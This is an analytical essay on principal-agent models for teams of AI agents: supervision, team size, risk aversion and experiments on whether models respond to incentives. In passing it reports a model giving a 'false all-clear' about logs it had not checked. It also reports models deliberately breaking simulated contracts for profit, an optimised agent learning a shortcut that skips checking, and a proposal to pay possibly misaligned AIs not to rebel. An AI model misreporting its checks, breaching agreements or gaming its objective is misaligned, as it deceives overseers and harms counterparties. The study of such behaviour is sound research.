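The supervisor's incentive problem doubles the principal's cost of checking, from k to 2k per unit. The first k pays for the work, and the second compensates the supervisor for the risk that makes it do the work. If the principal in the example could observe m and pay for it directly, it would run 50 agents, give each twice as much checking and earn 625, double what it earns when checking is hidden.

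Some of that gain looks attainable with an AI supervisor. The principal can log how many tokens the supervisor uses and which files it opens, which it could hardly do with a human manager. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* uses the term "false all-clear" for when a model checks only some of its teammates' logs, fails to report a deletion, and makes a claim about all of the logs. A record of which logs the model opened would show that the claim was unsupported. A token count wouldn't, and neither record can show whether the supervisor understood what it read.

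Adding supervisors does not solve the problem in this framework. In Liang and colleagues' model, several managers contribute to one shared measure, and each leaves part of the checking to the others. By their formula, a second supervisor in the example would cut the best team size from 25 agents to about 17 and profit from 312.5 to about 208. The principal would have to compensate both supervisors for the same risk.

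They find two exceptions. If each manager produces a separate measure of the whole team, adding a second manager is profitable only when the errors in the two measures tend to offset each other. It makes no difference when the errors are unrelated, and loses money when the managers tend to err in the same direction. Two copies of one AI model probably tend to err in the same direction. A second manager can also be profitable if the output price is high enough and the pair can divide the workers into two groups and measure each group much more precisely.

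### When a supervisor is worth its cost

Ray compares the supervisor with a fixed monitoring system that costs nothing. At σ = 0.10, profit is 312.5 with the supervisor and 250 with the fixed system. At σ = 0.15, it is 139 with the supervisor and 167 with the fixed system, so the best response to the noisier month is to dismiss the supervisor as well and run about seven agents under the fixed system. The two options are equally profitable at σ = 0.125.

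With a power function, the supervisor has to make the best team at least γ/(γ − 1) times as large to cover its cost, or twice as large when γ = 2. It does so at σ = 0.10, where the best team grows from 10 to 25, but not at σ = 0.15, where it grows from about 7 to 11.

A higher output price favors using a supervisor, because profit rises with the fourth power of the price when there is a supervisor and only with the square when there isn't. At σ = 0.15, the supervisor becomes worthwhile once the price rises from 10 to about 11. At σ = 0.10, it stops being worthwhile if the price falls below about 8.9.

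Ray also finds that a supervisor is worth hiring only at intermediate levels of noise. When noise is low, the fixed system is good enough, and when noise is high, the supervisor costs too much to motivate. In the example with 25 agents, the supervisor is worth hiring when σ is between about 0.019 and 0.148. Ray therefore suggests a life cycle in which a principal begins without a supervisor, hires one as measurement improves, and returns to a mechanical monitor once measurement is good.

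That finding assumes a fixed team size. If the principal can resize the team and noise follows a power function, the lower limit disappears, because a supervised team grows faster than an unsupervised one as noise falls. At σ = 0.05, the principal would earn 1,250 from 100 supervised agents and 500 from 20 unsupervised ones. The last step of the life cycle therefore happens only if something limits the team's size. For a small team, the intermediate range may not exist. At k = 25, no team of eleven or fewer agents does better with the supervisor at any noise level.

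The comparison is also somewhat biased against the supervisor because the supervisor replaces the fixed system instead of adding to it, whereas a retailer that hires a reviewer keeps its sales reports. If the variance were G(n)σ²/(1 + m), the principal could set β to zero and get the fixed system back, so having a supervisor available would never reduce its profit, though the principal might still use one very little.

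### Which supervisor for which team

When supervisors and workers vary in quality, a principal has to decide who checks whom. Ray recommends assigning the best supervisors to the best workers rather than the weakest. Liang and colleagues recommended the same for human teams in 2008.

Ray offers no separate proof, but the result follows from the profit formula. With γ = 2 and A = 1, profit is q⁴/(128c³rkσ²). A supervisor that checks at half the cost doubles the profit of whichever team it oversees, so the principal gains most by assigning it to the team whose profit is already highest.

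Suppose one team has c = 1 and another has c = 1.25, one supervisor has k = 25 and another has k = 50, and both teams need a supervisor. Pairing the better supervisor with the better team earns 312.5 from that team and 80 from the other, about 393 in total. The opposite pairing earns 156 from the better team and 160 from the other, about 316 in total.

This matters only if good supervisors are scarce. A principal that can run unlimited copies of its best checking model will use it for both teams, unless it costs so much more to run that checking with it is no cheaper. Human reviewers are scarce, so the result applies more directly to them. But Ray's model defines quality narrowly: a poor worker or supervisor is one whose effort or checking is expensive. It leaves out workers that are cheap and productive but occasionally do something disastrous, which are the ones a principal would most want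 its best reviewer to watch.

### Does a preference for safety mean less monitoring?

Ray interprets risk aversion (r) in AI agents as a preference for safety, which differs between developers. A stronger preference for safety leads to a smaller team, a weaker incentive for the supervisor, less monitoring and lower profit. Ray finds the fall in monitoring surprising and attributes it to the smaller team, which is also Ray's explanation for the effect of noise.

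The fall is less alarming than it sounds because only the total falls, not the amount per agent. The larger problem is that r may not have much to do with safety.

In the equations, r applies only to the workers' and the supervisor's own rewards. The principal, whose concern for safety ought to matter most, is indifferent to risk. An ordering agent that hid customer returns to keep its measured margin steady would do well by the standard of r, but the agents in the model can't do this or anything else harmful. They only choose how much effort to supply, and more effort is always good for output. Monitoring measures that effort more precisely but doesn't catch or prevent harmful behavior. Ray lists AI safety among the considerations the model leaves out.

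Suppose each agent has a one in a hundred chance per month of placing an order that would cost the retailer 1,000, and a review always catches it. Reviewing an additional 1% of an agent's orders then saves 0.1 a month on average. If the bad order would cost 10,000, the same review saves 1. The retailer should therefore review a larger share of each agent's orders when the possible damage is greater, regardless of how noisy its sales are or how risk-averse its agents are. Shrinking the team leaves fewer agents that could do damage, but checking each remaining agent is no less worthwhile. Ray's model cannot determine how much to monitor for harm because it doesn't include the cost of a bad order.

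Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) makes a better argument connecting risk aversion with safety. It recommends training AI systems to be risk-averse about resources, so that they would take $40 for certain over an even chance of $100 or nothing. If such a system turned out to have unintended goals, it would prefer a likely modest payment to a small chance of a successful rebellion, so people could in many circumstances pay it to cooperate.

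Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, tried to produce this disposition in four open models, using the same exponential utility function that Ray assumes. They wrote a description of a risk-averse character and trained each model to act as though it always had the description in front of it. The intended agent takes the certain $40 but still accepts some gambles, such as a 75 per cent chance of $600 over a certain $5.

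The training worked in part. When the researchers changed the format of the choices, the best versions of the two Qwen models picked the intended option 90 and 95 per cent of the time on average, against 46 to 57 per cent for versions trained directly on the original format. For the two Gemma models, the directly trained versions did as well or better. The larger Gemma model became too cautious on every question that tested whether it would still take a good gamble. All four models also came to favour immediate rewards more than before.

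If developers can train agents to be risk-averse, a principal can partly choose r. In Ray's model, a higher r only reduces profit, and with γ = 2 and a supervisor, doubling r halves profit. A principal relying on the model alone would therefore look for agents that were as close to risk-neutral as possible. This is the opposite of what Forethought recommends, because the model leaves out rebellion, which risk aversion could discourage.

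## Models of human teams that give different answers

Ray's main advice for a noisy month is to run fewer agents and leave their incentives mostly alone. In other models of human teams, riskier work calls for either a larger team or a smaller team with weaker incentives. The answers differ mainly because the models differ in what the risk is, who bears it and what stops the team from growing.

### Larger teams for riskier projects

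Fu, Subramanian and Venkateswaran come close to the opposite conclusion in *Project Characteristics, Incentives, and Team Production*. In their model, risk comes from the project itself and not just from its measurement, and workers bear part of it through their pay. Free-riding and the cost of monitoring limit the team's size. A riskier project then calls for more workers and weaker incentives, and a more profitable one for fewer workers and stronger incentives. Incentives respond more to risk when team size can be chosen than when it is fixed, whereas in Ray's model they respond less.

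The three economists point to broad trends that fit their predictions. Firm-specific risk has risen, average earnings have declined and firms have become flatter. Better information technology, which probably makes monitoring cheaper, has coincided with larger teams. Many other things changed over the same period, so these trends are weak evidence for any particular model of teams.

A simpler case shows how risk can be a reason to use more workers. In Ray's model, every extra unit of output is worth q, however much the team already produces. That may not be true of the retailer, because further effort adds little value once its agents have priced every product and placed every order.

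Suppose the retailer needs 40 units of effort in total, can measure each agent separately and pays a fixed cost F of 10 for each agent it runs. With n agents, each must supply 40/n units, and when c = 1 that takes an incentive strength of 40/n. If E is the total effort needed, the retailer's cost is

E²c(1 + rcσ²)/(2n) + nF

and it is lowest at

**n = E√[c(1 + rcσ²)/(2F)]**

When rcσ² rises from 0.25 in the ordinary month to 1 in the erratic month, the retailer's best choice changes from 10 agents at b = 4 to 13 agents at b = 3.1. Compensation for risk rises with the square of b, so it is cheaper to spread the same work over more agents with weaker incentives. The saving is small, since the work in the erratic month costs 253 with 13 agents and would have cost 260 with 10.

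This result depends on measuring the agents separately. If the retailer sees only a joint result whose noise grows with the square of team size, as in Ray's main example, raising σ² from 0.01 to 0.04 shrinks the best team from seven agents to four. Those four must do the work that seven did, so b rises from 5.7 to 10.

Rauh's *The O-ring theory of the firm* makes a similar distinction for production in which one worker's shirking can do serious damage. Hidden effort makes the firm smaller than ideal only when the principal can monitor the team's output but not each worker's. A principal who can monitor individual output tends to run a large firm with weak incentives.

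### When the output itself is uncertain

Erratic demand also makes the value of the agents' work uncertain. A sensible order for umbrellas is worth little if the month is dry, and measuring the ordering agent's effort perfectly would not change that. The retailer bears this uncertainty itself unless it passes some of it on through the agents' rewards.

Suppose a unit of effort is worth 10 on average, with variance s², and the same uncertainty affects every agent's work. If a team supplies E units of effort, the value of its work has variance s²E². For a principal with risk aversion λ, this risk is equivalent to a loss of λs²E²/2. The loss grows with the square of total effort, so each extra agent adds more to it than the one before.

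This example keeps the separate measures, the fixed cost of 10 per agent and rcσ² at 0.25, and sets λs² to 0.125. The best team again has 10 agents at b = 4, and profit after allowing for risk is 100. If s² doubles, the best team has 5 agents, still at b = 4, and profit falls to 50. A principal that kept all 10 agents and adjusted only their incentives would lower b to 2.7 and make 33. So cutting the team can make sense even when measurement is no noisier than before.

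A large chain might treat this project as a small part of its business and be nearly indifferent to the risk. In that case λ is close to zero, and output uncertainty hardly limits the team.

Incentives stay at 4 here because an agent's effort is worth the same in a small team as in a large one. If agents make one another more productive, perhaps by sharing what they learn about customers, a smaller team makes each remaining agent's effort less valuable. When that effect is strong enough, the best b falls as the team shrinks.

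Here, a supervisor could also reduce s² itself by researching demand. It can't do this in Ray's equations, where checking only improves measurement. Halving s² doubles the best team size in this example, so a better forecast may be worth more to the retailer than closer checking.

### Why incentives hold steady in some models and not others

More risk usually weakens incentives directly. It can also change the size of the team, and the overall effect depends on whether the team grows or shrinks and whether a smaller team supports stronger or weaker incentives. In Ray's model, the team shrinks, which offsets the direct effect. In *Project Characteristics, Incentives, and Team Production*, the team grows and incentives weaken further. When agents make one another much more productive, the team shrinks, but the smaller team calls for weaker incentives, so incentives again weaken further.

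| Case | What is uncertain | Who bears the risk | What limits the team | Best team size when risk rises | Best b when risk rises |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ray, fixed monitor | Measurement | Agents | Noise that grows faster than the team | Smaller | Same, or slightly lower |
| *Project Characteristics, Incentives, and Team Production* | The project | Workers, through their pay | Free-riding and monitoring costs | Larger | Lower, by more than in a fixed team |
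| Fixed workload, separate measures | Measurement | Agents | Fixed cost per agent | Larger | Lower |
| Fixed workload, one joint measure (γ = 2) | Measurement | Agents | Fixed cost per agent and growing noise | Smaller | Higher |
| Uncertain value of output | Output | Principal | Fixed cost per agent and the principal's exposure | Smaller | Same, or lower if agents make one another much more productive |

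### Which agents to check

A principal also has to decide how to divide its checking within a team. Two papers on this question drop the assumption that agents are averse to risk, which suits AI agents worst, and treat them as indifferent to it. Motivating these agents is still expensive because the principal can never pay an agent less than zero, which rules out the large upfront charges in Ray's contracts.

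Gershkov and Winter (2015), in *Formal versus Informal Monitoring in Teams*, ask when peer monitoring can replace monitoring by the principal. Their agents act in sequence, and each has some chance of seeing whether an earlier agent worked or shirked. The principal never learns what they saw. It can buy an imperfect check on any agent, and under the cheapest contract it pays an agent only if the project succeeds and the check detects no shirking.

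Letting agents see whether their colleagues work helps when efforts are complements, meaning that each agent's work adds more to the chance of success if the others work too. An agent that sees a colleague shirk then has less reason to work. The earlier agent knows that if it shirks, others may too, and it could lose its pay because the project fails.

Gershkov and Winter recommend checking later agents more closely than earlier ones, because a check saves less on an agent whom later agents can see. In an example with two agents, effort costs each agent 1, and the project succeeds with probability 0.9 if both work, 0.5 if one does and 0.3 if neither does. With no checks, the principal must pay the first agent 2.25 on average if the second cannot see the first, but only 1.5 if the second always can. A check that is right 80 per cent of the time reduces the payment from 2.25 to 1.16 if the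 second agent cannot see the first, saving 1.09, and from 1.5 to 1.09 if it can, saving only 0.41. Checking the second agent saves 1.09 in both cases, since no one acts after it.

If the middle probability is 0.7 instead of 0.5, the second worker adds less than the first, so their efforts are substitutes. An agent that sees a colleague shirk then has more reason to work, so being seen doesn't deter shirking. The same check saves 3.26 for either agent, whatever they can see of each other. The principal therefore needs to check agents more closely when their efforts are substitutes, and letting them watch one another doesn't reduce that need.

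By this reasoning, a retailer whose agents forecast, price and order in sequence should check the ordering agent most closely. But the model covers only motivation. A bad forecast can spoil every later decision even when all the agents are trying hard, which is a reason to check the forecasting agent. The deterrent also works only if agents cut their effort when a colleague shirks and the colleague expects this, but copies of a language model may do neither.

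In *Monitoring Teams*, Halac, Kremer and Winter (2024) consider a principal that has only a few performance measures and must choose which agents to measure together. Each measure shows only whether everyone in a group finished their tasks. An agent that expects its colleagues to shirk has little reason to work for a group bonus, so that expectation can become self-fulfilling. To prevent this, the principal pays one agent enough to work whatever the others do, a second enough to work given that the first will, and so on through the group. Preventing shirking this way costs more in larger groups.

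Suppose effort raises an agent's chance of finishing from 0.4 to 0.8, and that effort costs 1 for two of the agents and 2 for the other two. The formula of Halac and colleagues gives these expected bonuses:

| Grouping | Expected bonuses |
|---|---|
| All four agents together | 36 |
| The best split into three agents and one | 20 |
| Two pairs, each with equal effort costs | 18 |
| Two pairs, each with one low-cost and one high-cost agent | 16 |
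| Every agent measured separately | 12 |

The principal should use every measure it can afford, make the groups equal in size, and mix agents with low and high effort costs within each group. These rules hold whatever the chances of finishing are, so a change in the market does not by itself require new groups. If the order of the work determines which agents can share a measure, the principal may not be able to mix them and should then tend to put high-cost agents in smaller groups.

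Total bonuses fall further, to 12, if the principal picks one agent at random to measure separately and pays each agent a bonus only when that agent is picked. Halac and colleagues doubt that this is practical, because agents must not know the grouping in advance and employers normally have to set up their measures beforehand. It may be easier with AI agents, because a principal that keeps complete logs can choose whose work to evaluate after the work is done.

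### The evidence from firms and farms

The prediction that noise weakens incentives has little support in the studies that Prendergast (2002) reviewed in *The Tenuous Trade-Off between Risk and Incentives*. Of the eleven studies of executives' pay, three found weaker incentives where risk was higher, three found stronger ones and five found no significant relationship. All three studies of sharecroppers found that farmers kept a larger share of the crop where returns were riskier. Three of the five studies of franchising found that firms in riskier settings were more likely to franchise a shop, which gives the franchisee much stronger incentives than a salaried manager has. The other two found no relationship.

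Liang and colleagues' explanation, that firms resize their teams instead of changing pay, could account for the studies that find no relationship. It does not readily explain the positive results, and it does not apply to a sharecropping contract with one farmer, where there is no team to resize. Models in which resizing makes incentives respond more fit the evidence worse, because they predict a stronger negative relationship than the one-agent model does.

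Prendergast's explanation is that firms delegate more when they face more uncertainty. A construction company with long experience in Canada can tell its manager there what to do, check that the manager does it and pay a salary with a small bonus. In Armenia, the company doesn't know which decisions are right, so it leaves them to the local manager and ties the manager's pay to the project's profit.

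In the simplest version of the model, two tasks look equally good to the principal, but the agent knows which one will pay more. If each task's return has standard deviation σ, letting the agent choose raises the expected return by σ/√π. The agent also has a favourite task, so it will choose well only if the principal pays for results. Suppose measuring results costs 4 more than checking effort, and ignore the small value the agent puts on its favourite task. When σ is 5, letting the agent choose adds only 2.8, so the principal should assign a task and check effort. When σ is 10, it adds 5.6, so the principal should delegate and reward results. Agents in this model are indifferent to risk, so the principal doesn't have to compensate them for the risk that strong incentives usually impose.

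Rao's 1971 study of farmers in Andhra Pradesh, which Prendergast cites, fits this account well. Tobacco yields were less certain than rice yields, yet tobacco farmers were more likely to pay a fixed rent and keep the whole crop. Tobacco farmers could adjust how much land they planted when prices changed. Most rice land was unsuitable for anything else, so rice farmers had fewer decisions to make and less need for incentives to decide well.

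The argument can reverse if uncertainty also makes results easier to manipulate. A surgeon whose pay depends on mortality rates can avoid difficult patients, and colleagues are less likely to notice this in experimental surgery than in routine appendectomies. Prendergast therefore expects stronger incentives under uncertainty only where good measures of output exist. Prendergast also suggests another explanation, that people who mind risk less choose riskier work, where they can accept stronger incentives.

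A later paper, *Uncertainty, Risk, and Incentives* (He, Li and colleagues, 2013), distinguishes random swings in a firm's results from uncertainty about how profitable its projects are. In the model, more effort on an unfamiliar project makes its results more informative, which improves later investment decisions. This can justify stronger incentives when profitability is uncertain, provided the manager is not too risk-averse.

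He and colleagues' data on executives mostly fit their model. Pay depended more on performance in younger firms, firms with fewer tangible assets and firms where analysts' earnings forecasts were less accurate, all signs of uncertain profitability. Allowing for this uncertainty partly restored the negative link between ordinary volatility and incentives. But they caution that their indicators may also reflect growth opportunities, and that incentives may lead managers to choose uncertain projects, rather than uncertainty leading firms to offer stronger incentives.

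In *Revisiting the Trade-off Between Risk and Incentives*, Corgnet and Hernán-González ran a laboratory workplace in which they controlled the noise in the link between effort and output. When the link was noisier, principals raised fixed pay and lowered performance pay, as the one-agent model predicts. Contrary to the model, workers produced substantially more in the noisy condition, despite their weaker incentives. So the trade-off may influence how employers set pay but still predict poorly how much people produce.

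### What the retailer needs to find out

An erratic month could involve any of these kinds of uncertainty, and the retailer can check its own records for each. If better records would explain most of the swing that comparable shops do not share, the problem is measurement. If the retailer would still be unsure what its stock was worth even with better records, the output itself is uncertain, and the retailer's tolerance for losses should affect how many agents it runs.

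The retailer also needs to know whether its agents can see something it can't. An agent that reads the news and reliably spots which products will sell should have more freedom and a reward tied to results. If the agent's choices do no better than a fixed rule, the retailer should have it follow the rule and check that it does. A trial on a few product lines could show which case applies.

To test whether additional effort is still worth paying for, the retailer could run a similar trial, giving the agents on some product lines twice the compute and comparing margins with the other lines. If margins hardly change, the workload is close to fixed. In that case, the retailer should respond to noisier measurements by using more agents with weaker incentives, provided it can measure each agent separately. If it can't, fewer agents with stronger incentives may be better.

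Every model here assumes that agents work harder when their rewards rise, so an overseer should check that its AI agents do before acting on the models' results.

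## Experiments on whether AI agents respond to incentives

In *Governing AI Agents*, Noam Kolt, a law professor at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, doubts that paying AI agents for results will change what they do. Kolt argues that incentive pay relies on self-interest, which an AI agent may not have. Developers might be able to give agents self-interest, but an agent that cared about its own resources would have a conflict of interest with whoever it worked for, which is the problem incentive pay is meant to solve. Kolt also argues that incentives often address the wrong problem. For example, a customer-service agent that misstates a company's policy in an unfamiliar case lacks competence rather than motivation.

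In *Teaming Up with AI*, Nicole Immorlica and Inbal Talgam-Cohen instead recommend treating agents as if they maximised money, partly because the companies that provide them do. They cite a drop in the quality of Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code. Its creator attributed the drop to design changes that let the model decide how long to think and set its default effort to a middling level. This is good evidence that providers respond to costs, but weak evidence that a model would work harder for a bonus, because people at the company chose those settings. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen themselves say that it is unclear how responsive agents are to incentives, and that this depends on training.

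### Promises of pay

*Artificial Effort* (Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on eight tasks that economists use to measure how hard people work, such as adding numbers, counting the zeros in a grid and solving small sudokus. Each model attempted each task 20 times. The researchers varied whether the prompt offered money for each correct answer and whether it told the model to behave like a human participant. Neither the offer of money nor the instruction made a significant difference.

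Average accuracy was 90 per cent or more on half the tasks, so pay could not help much there. But it was only 25 per cent on sudoku and 27 per cent on counting zeros, which left plenty of room for improvement. The models had few ways to try harder, because Belotti and colleagues had already set reasoning effort to "high" where a model allowed it, and they marked any answer that needed more than 2,048 tokens as wrong. Changing the model made far more difference than promising it money, which fits Kolt's point about competence. GPT-5.2 solved 85 per cent of the sudokus, compared with the average of 25 per cent.

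Su tried a stronger message, telling the agent that its bonus and continued employment depended on success. On 60 tasks such as scheduling meetings and answering questions about documents, a small model succeeded 87 per cent of the time with this message and 90 per cent without it. The difference could easily be chance (p = 0.62). The trial could also have missed a modest effect, because only the 15 scheduling tasks were hard enough to show one.

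### More compute

Su also varied the agent's resources. In the basic setup, the small model had one attempt and 1,200 thinking tokens. In the richer setup, a stronger model with 3,000 thinking tokens took the more valuable tasks, and every task got an outside check and one retry with feedback. With the neutral prompt, success on the scheduling tasks rose from 9 out of 15 to all 15. The richer setup cost 4.8 times as much over the whole set of tasks.

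The extra resources look like added capability rather than an incentive. Su assigned them by the value of the task before any work began, so they fail Su's own condition that a reward must depend on verified results. A different model also did most of the extra thinking, so the small one had no chance to respond. Because the model, the token budget, the checking and the retry all changed together, we can't tell from the trial which of them helped.

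The value of completed tasks per unit of compute fell from 6.64 with the basic setup to 1.62 with the richer one. Su calculates that, by this measure, the extra compute would have been worthwhile only if the basic setup had succeeded less than about 21 per cent of the time. A retailer that loses far more from a bad order than it spends on tokens could still reasonably choose the richer setup.

Compute would become an incentive if an agent's verified record determined its next compute budget and the agent took this into account. Su tested such a scheme only in a simulation, whose agents respond to rewards because Su programmed them to. Even there, raising the bonus by 50 per cent had no clear effect on the return per unit of cost. Cutting the agents' average permission level from about 3.6 to 1 on a scale of 0 to 4 reduced the return by 75 per cent.

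### Payoffs that conflict

Clearer evidence that agents respond to incentives comes from tasks in which an agent must choose between its own payoff and the team's. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Malenfant, 2026) describes a game in which two agents each pick one of several options with visible scores. One option in each set is unsafe, and only the other agent can find out which. If an agent's options score 13, 8, 6 and 2, and the 13 is unsafe, it should pick the 8. Its partner can either answer an easy question for a reward of 0.35, or give up that reward, pay a cost k to learn which option is unsafe, and post a warning that mostly benefits the other agent.

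To isolate the incentive, Malenfant tested each model with a scripted partner. If the model helps, the team succeeds; if it doesn't, the team fails. Success is worth 1 in total, and the model receives a share α of it, which has the same role as incentive strength b. The model also earns 0.15 for its own final choice in either case. Helping therefore pays 0.15 + α − k, and not helping pays 0.15 + 0.35. The two are equal at

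**α\*(k) = 0.35 + k**

If k is 0.10, a model that cares only about its own payoff should help when its share is above 0.45. Helping was better for the group at every cost Malenfant tried, because the highest was 0.40.

Each model made 3,015 decisions across 67 combinations of cost and share. The models also answered separate questions about which action would pay them more, and each got at least 99.7 per cent right. The table shows how often each model helped.

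| Model | All cases where helping lost it money | Loss of 0.05 | No gain or loss | Gain of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | 0% | 69% | 100% |
| Nemotron-3 Ultra | 0% | 0% | 3% | 99.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 46% | 15% | 100% | 100% |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 70% | 67% | 79% | 99% |
| Fable 5 | 97.9% | 99.8% | 100% | 100% |

GPT-5.6 Sol and Nemotron-3 Ultra behaved almost exactly as the formula predicts. On average, the share at which a model began to help more than half the time differed from the prediction by 0.013 for Sol, 0.024 for Nemotron and 0.030 for Opus 4.8.

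Opus 4.8 followed the formula only near the boundary. It helped in about 67 per cent of cases when it had no share in the team's success, in 15 per cent when its share was just too small to make helping worthwhile, and in every case once the share was large enough. For an agent like this, weakening the incentive slightly could reduce effort, while weakening it much more could restore some of that effort.

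Fable 5 helped in 97.9 per cent of the cases where helping lowered its own payoff. In its stated reasons, it typically noted the higher payoff from not helping but gave priority to the other agent's safety. This is closer to Kolt's point about self-interest than to the one about competence, since the model identified the payoffs correctly. Because it already helped in nearly every case, a principal would gain almost nothing by raising the model's share.

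The payoffs in this game are only text, like the bonuses that Belotti and colleagues promised. The agents can't spend them, so by Su's conditions they are not real rewards. Some models followed them anyway, probably because the prompt made the private payoff the agent's objective, and the payoff rule then determined which action was better. Offering money for correct answers doesn't change the objective or which answer is better, because a correct answer is already the goal.

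### When the partner is another agent

Malenfant also ran the game with two copies of the same model and no script. In this version, Fable 5 helped in 56 per cent of cases when helping was free, 6 per cent when k was 0.15 and none when k was 0.40. One possible reason is that the script had made the harm from not helping certain. Whatever the reason, a principal can't assume an agent that ignores its private payoff in a simple test will also ignore it at work.

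GPT-5.6 Sol helped in 99 per cent of cases at a cost of 0.15 and in 4 per cent at 0.40. When the reward for team success rose from 0.20 to 0.40, with k at 0.10, Sol's rate of helping rose from zero to 90 per cent and Opus 4.8's from 2 to 89 per cent. The one-agent formula, e = b/c, predicts a gradual rise in effort instead of a jump. But agents in the game can only help or not help, so it can't show whether they adjust their effort gradually.

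Larger groups made helping riskier. Each agent still earned 0.50 if the team succeeded, but the team succeeded only if every agent made the right final choice. With k at 0.10, helping costs 0.45 in total, so it pays only if the chance that everyone else helps is above 0.45/0.50, or 90 per cent. In a pair, the other agent must help 90 per cent of the time. In a group of ten, each of the other nine must help almost 99 per cent of the time. Malenfant ran groups of up to ten with every model in the table except Fable 5:

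| Share of agents that helped | 2 agents | 5 agents | 10 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 97% | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 90% | 38% | 15% |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 48% | 27% | 18% |
| Nemotron-3 Ultra | 37% | 41% | 44% |

Opus 4.8 took the private reward more often as the group grew. Muse Spark's decline is harder to interpret, because it also gave fewer valid answers in larger groups. Sol kept helping even when stopping would have been in its own interest. If each of an agent's nine partners helped 96 per cent of the time, all nine would help only about 69 per cent of the time.

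In Ray's model, team size doesn't affect an agent's effort at a given b, because each unit of effort adds to the result whatever the others do. The results for Opus 4.8 suggest that this may not hold when the project needs every agent to do its part. Shrinking the team could then raise the remaining agents' effort, which is a reason for smaller teams that doesn't depend on noise.

### Using results to change the agent

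A principal can also use results to adjust the agent itself. Malenfant ran a program that repeatedly rewrote each model's instructions to raise its score in the game. Muse Spark's team success rose from 22 to 100 per cent, but its rate of helping fell from 51 to 0.3 per cent. In this version of the game, the highest-scoring option was always the unsafe one. The new instructions were to avoid that option and take the next-highest, so the agents no longer needed to check anything.

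The shortcut failed when conditions changed. When Malenfant broke the link between an option's score and its safety, the team's success rate fell to 12.5 per cent. It fell to zero when the lowest-scoring option became the unsafe one. With its original instructions, Muse Spark succeeded in 89 and 100 per cent of these games, respectively. If a retailer tunes an ordering agent on results from ordinary months, the agent might similarly learn to repeat last week's order without checking demand, and the retailer wouldn't notice until demand became erratic.

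Malenfant prevented this by changing what earned credit. The revised method tests the agents on situations that look identical but have different right answers, and credits checking only when it improves the result in all of them. In all three versions, Muse Spark then helped every time and succeeded in every game.

### Contracts that change the choice of model

Sreenivas and Larson show how an outside agent's share of the value it produces affects its choice of language model and its token budget. Quality rises with tokens towards a ceiling M, which is higher for the better model. With a given model, the agent spends nothing until its share α exceeds a threshold τ, which equals the cost per token divided by the quality the first token adds. Above that threshold, the agent's best token budget produces quality M(1 − τ/α).

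Suppose the cheaper model has a ceiling of 60 and a threshold of 0.04, and the better model has a ceiling of 90 and a threshold of 0.09. Raising the agent's share from 0.20 to 0.41 improves quality only from 48 to 54. At about 0.42, the agent switches to the better model, and quality jumps to 71. The principal does best by offering a share just large enough to cause the switch.

If the cost of compute doubles for both models, all the thresholds double too, and the agent won't switch to the more expensive model until its share reaches about 0.83. At that price, the principal does better to cut the share to about 0.28 and accept the cheaper model. The best share rises with the cost of compute when only one model is available, but a cost increase can lower it when the agent can choose between models.

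To test their predictions, Sreenivas and Larson fitted the model to six pairs of open models answering mathematics and general-knowledge questions. Simple learning algorithms then played both the principal and the agent and settled on choices close to the predicted ones. These algorithms learn from the payoffs of earlier choices, so the experiment doesn't show that a language model would respond to a written contract. But a contractor could use similar software to choose its models, and that software would respond to incentives.

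*Teaming Up with AI* describes a related calculation by Saig and colleagues for a user who wants a provider to use GPT-4o rather than a cheaper model. Under the best contract, the user pays $0.03 for a long answer without further checks. A stronger model inspects short answers, and the user pays $0.47 for each good one. This leaves the user 14 per cent better off than under the best simpler contract. The calculation uses existing data on the models' answers, so it assumes that the provider responds to money.

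### Breaking a contract for profit

An agent that responds to payoffs may also cheat when it gets the chance. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (Sajja and colleagues, 2026) had three models act as customers or suppliers in simulated eleven-week catering contracts. The prompt told each model simply to maximise its own payoff. Against partners that kept to the contract as long as the model did, the models broke it in 16 to 90 per cent of games. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest rate when acting as a customer, and it typically withheld the final payment after all the food had arrived.

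Incompetence explains only some of the breaches. The models broke contracts that were easy to keep about as often as difficult ones. A preliminary analysis of their reasoning classed 94 per cent of breaches by customers as deliberate, but only 56 per cent of those by suppliers.

Breaches fell sharply, to between 3 and 13 per cent of games, when Sajja and colleagues told the models not to break the contract first, or that they would deal with the same partner again. The models' payoffs also fell, often substantially. Prompts can therefore change behaviour when they rule out an action or change its consequences. A retailer that tells its purchasing agent only to maximise margin should add an instruction to honour its contracts, and should expect to give up some margin.

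### What stands in for risk aversion

Even if an agent responds to rewards, the usual argument for weakening them in a noisy month applies only if the agent is also risk-averse. Training, a limited budget, or a penalty for variable results that the principal writes into the agent's objective could make it so. The penalty is the easiest of these to work with because the principal chooses r, the degree of risk aversion, and so knows its value.

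The test Dhoot and colleagues used shows which hypothetical gambles a trained model accepts, but not how much reward an agent at work would give up for steadier results.

Malenfant's two-agent game could provide a better measure of risk tolerance. At a cost of 0.10, helping pays 0.55 if the partner also helps and −0.10 if it doesn't, while not helping pays 0.50 if the partner helps and 0.35 if it doesn't. Sol may be willing to help because it tolerates risk or because it expects its partner to help, and the existing results don't show which. A researcher could test this by telling the agent the exact chance that its partner will help. A risk-neutral agent should start helping when that chance passes 90 per cent. Under the exponential utility that Ray assumes, an agent with r = 1 should wait until it passes about 93 per cent, and one with r = 2 until about 95 per cent.

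### When incentive strength is a usable setting

The case for adjusting incentive strength is strongest when an outside contractor supplies the agent. The contractor pays for the compute and keeps the profit, so a larger reward can lead it to use a better model or more tokens, even if pay doesn't affect how the model behaves. A retailer that runs its own agents can choose the model and the token budget directly, which is simpler and more reliable than rewarding an agent for choosing them well.

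Rewards can still help the retailer's own agents make trade-offs that the retailer can't settle in advance, such as whether a pricing agent should use tokens to check another agent's forecast. The reward must be part of the agent's objective or learning rule, and it must depend on results that the agent can't fake or reach by a shortcut.

The retailer still shouldn't use e = b/c to predict how much effort will change. In the earlier one-agent example, the best b fell from 8 to 5 in the erratic month, and effort fell with it. An agent that responds in steps, as Sol did, might ignore that cut or stop doing part of the job.

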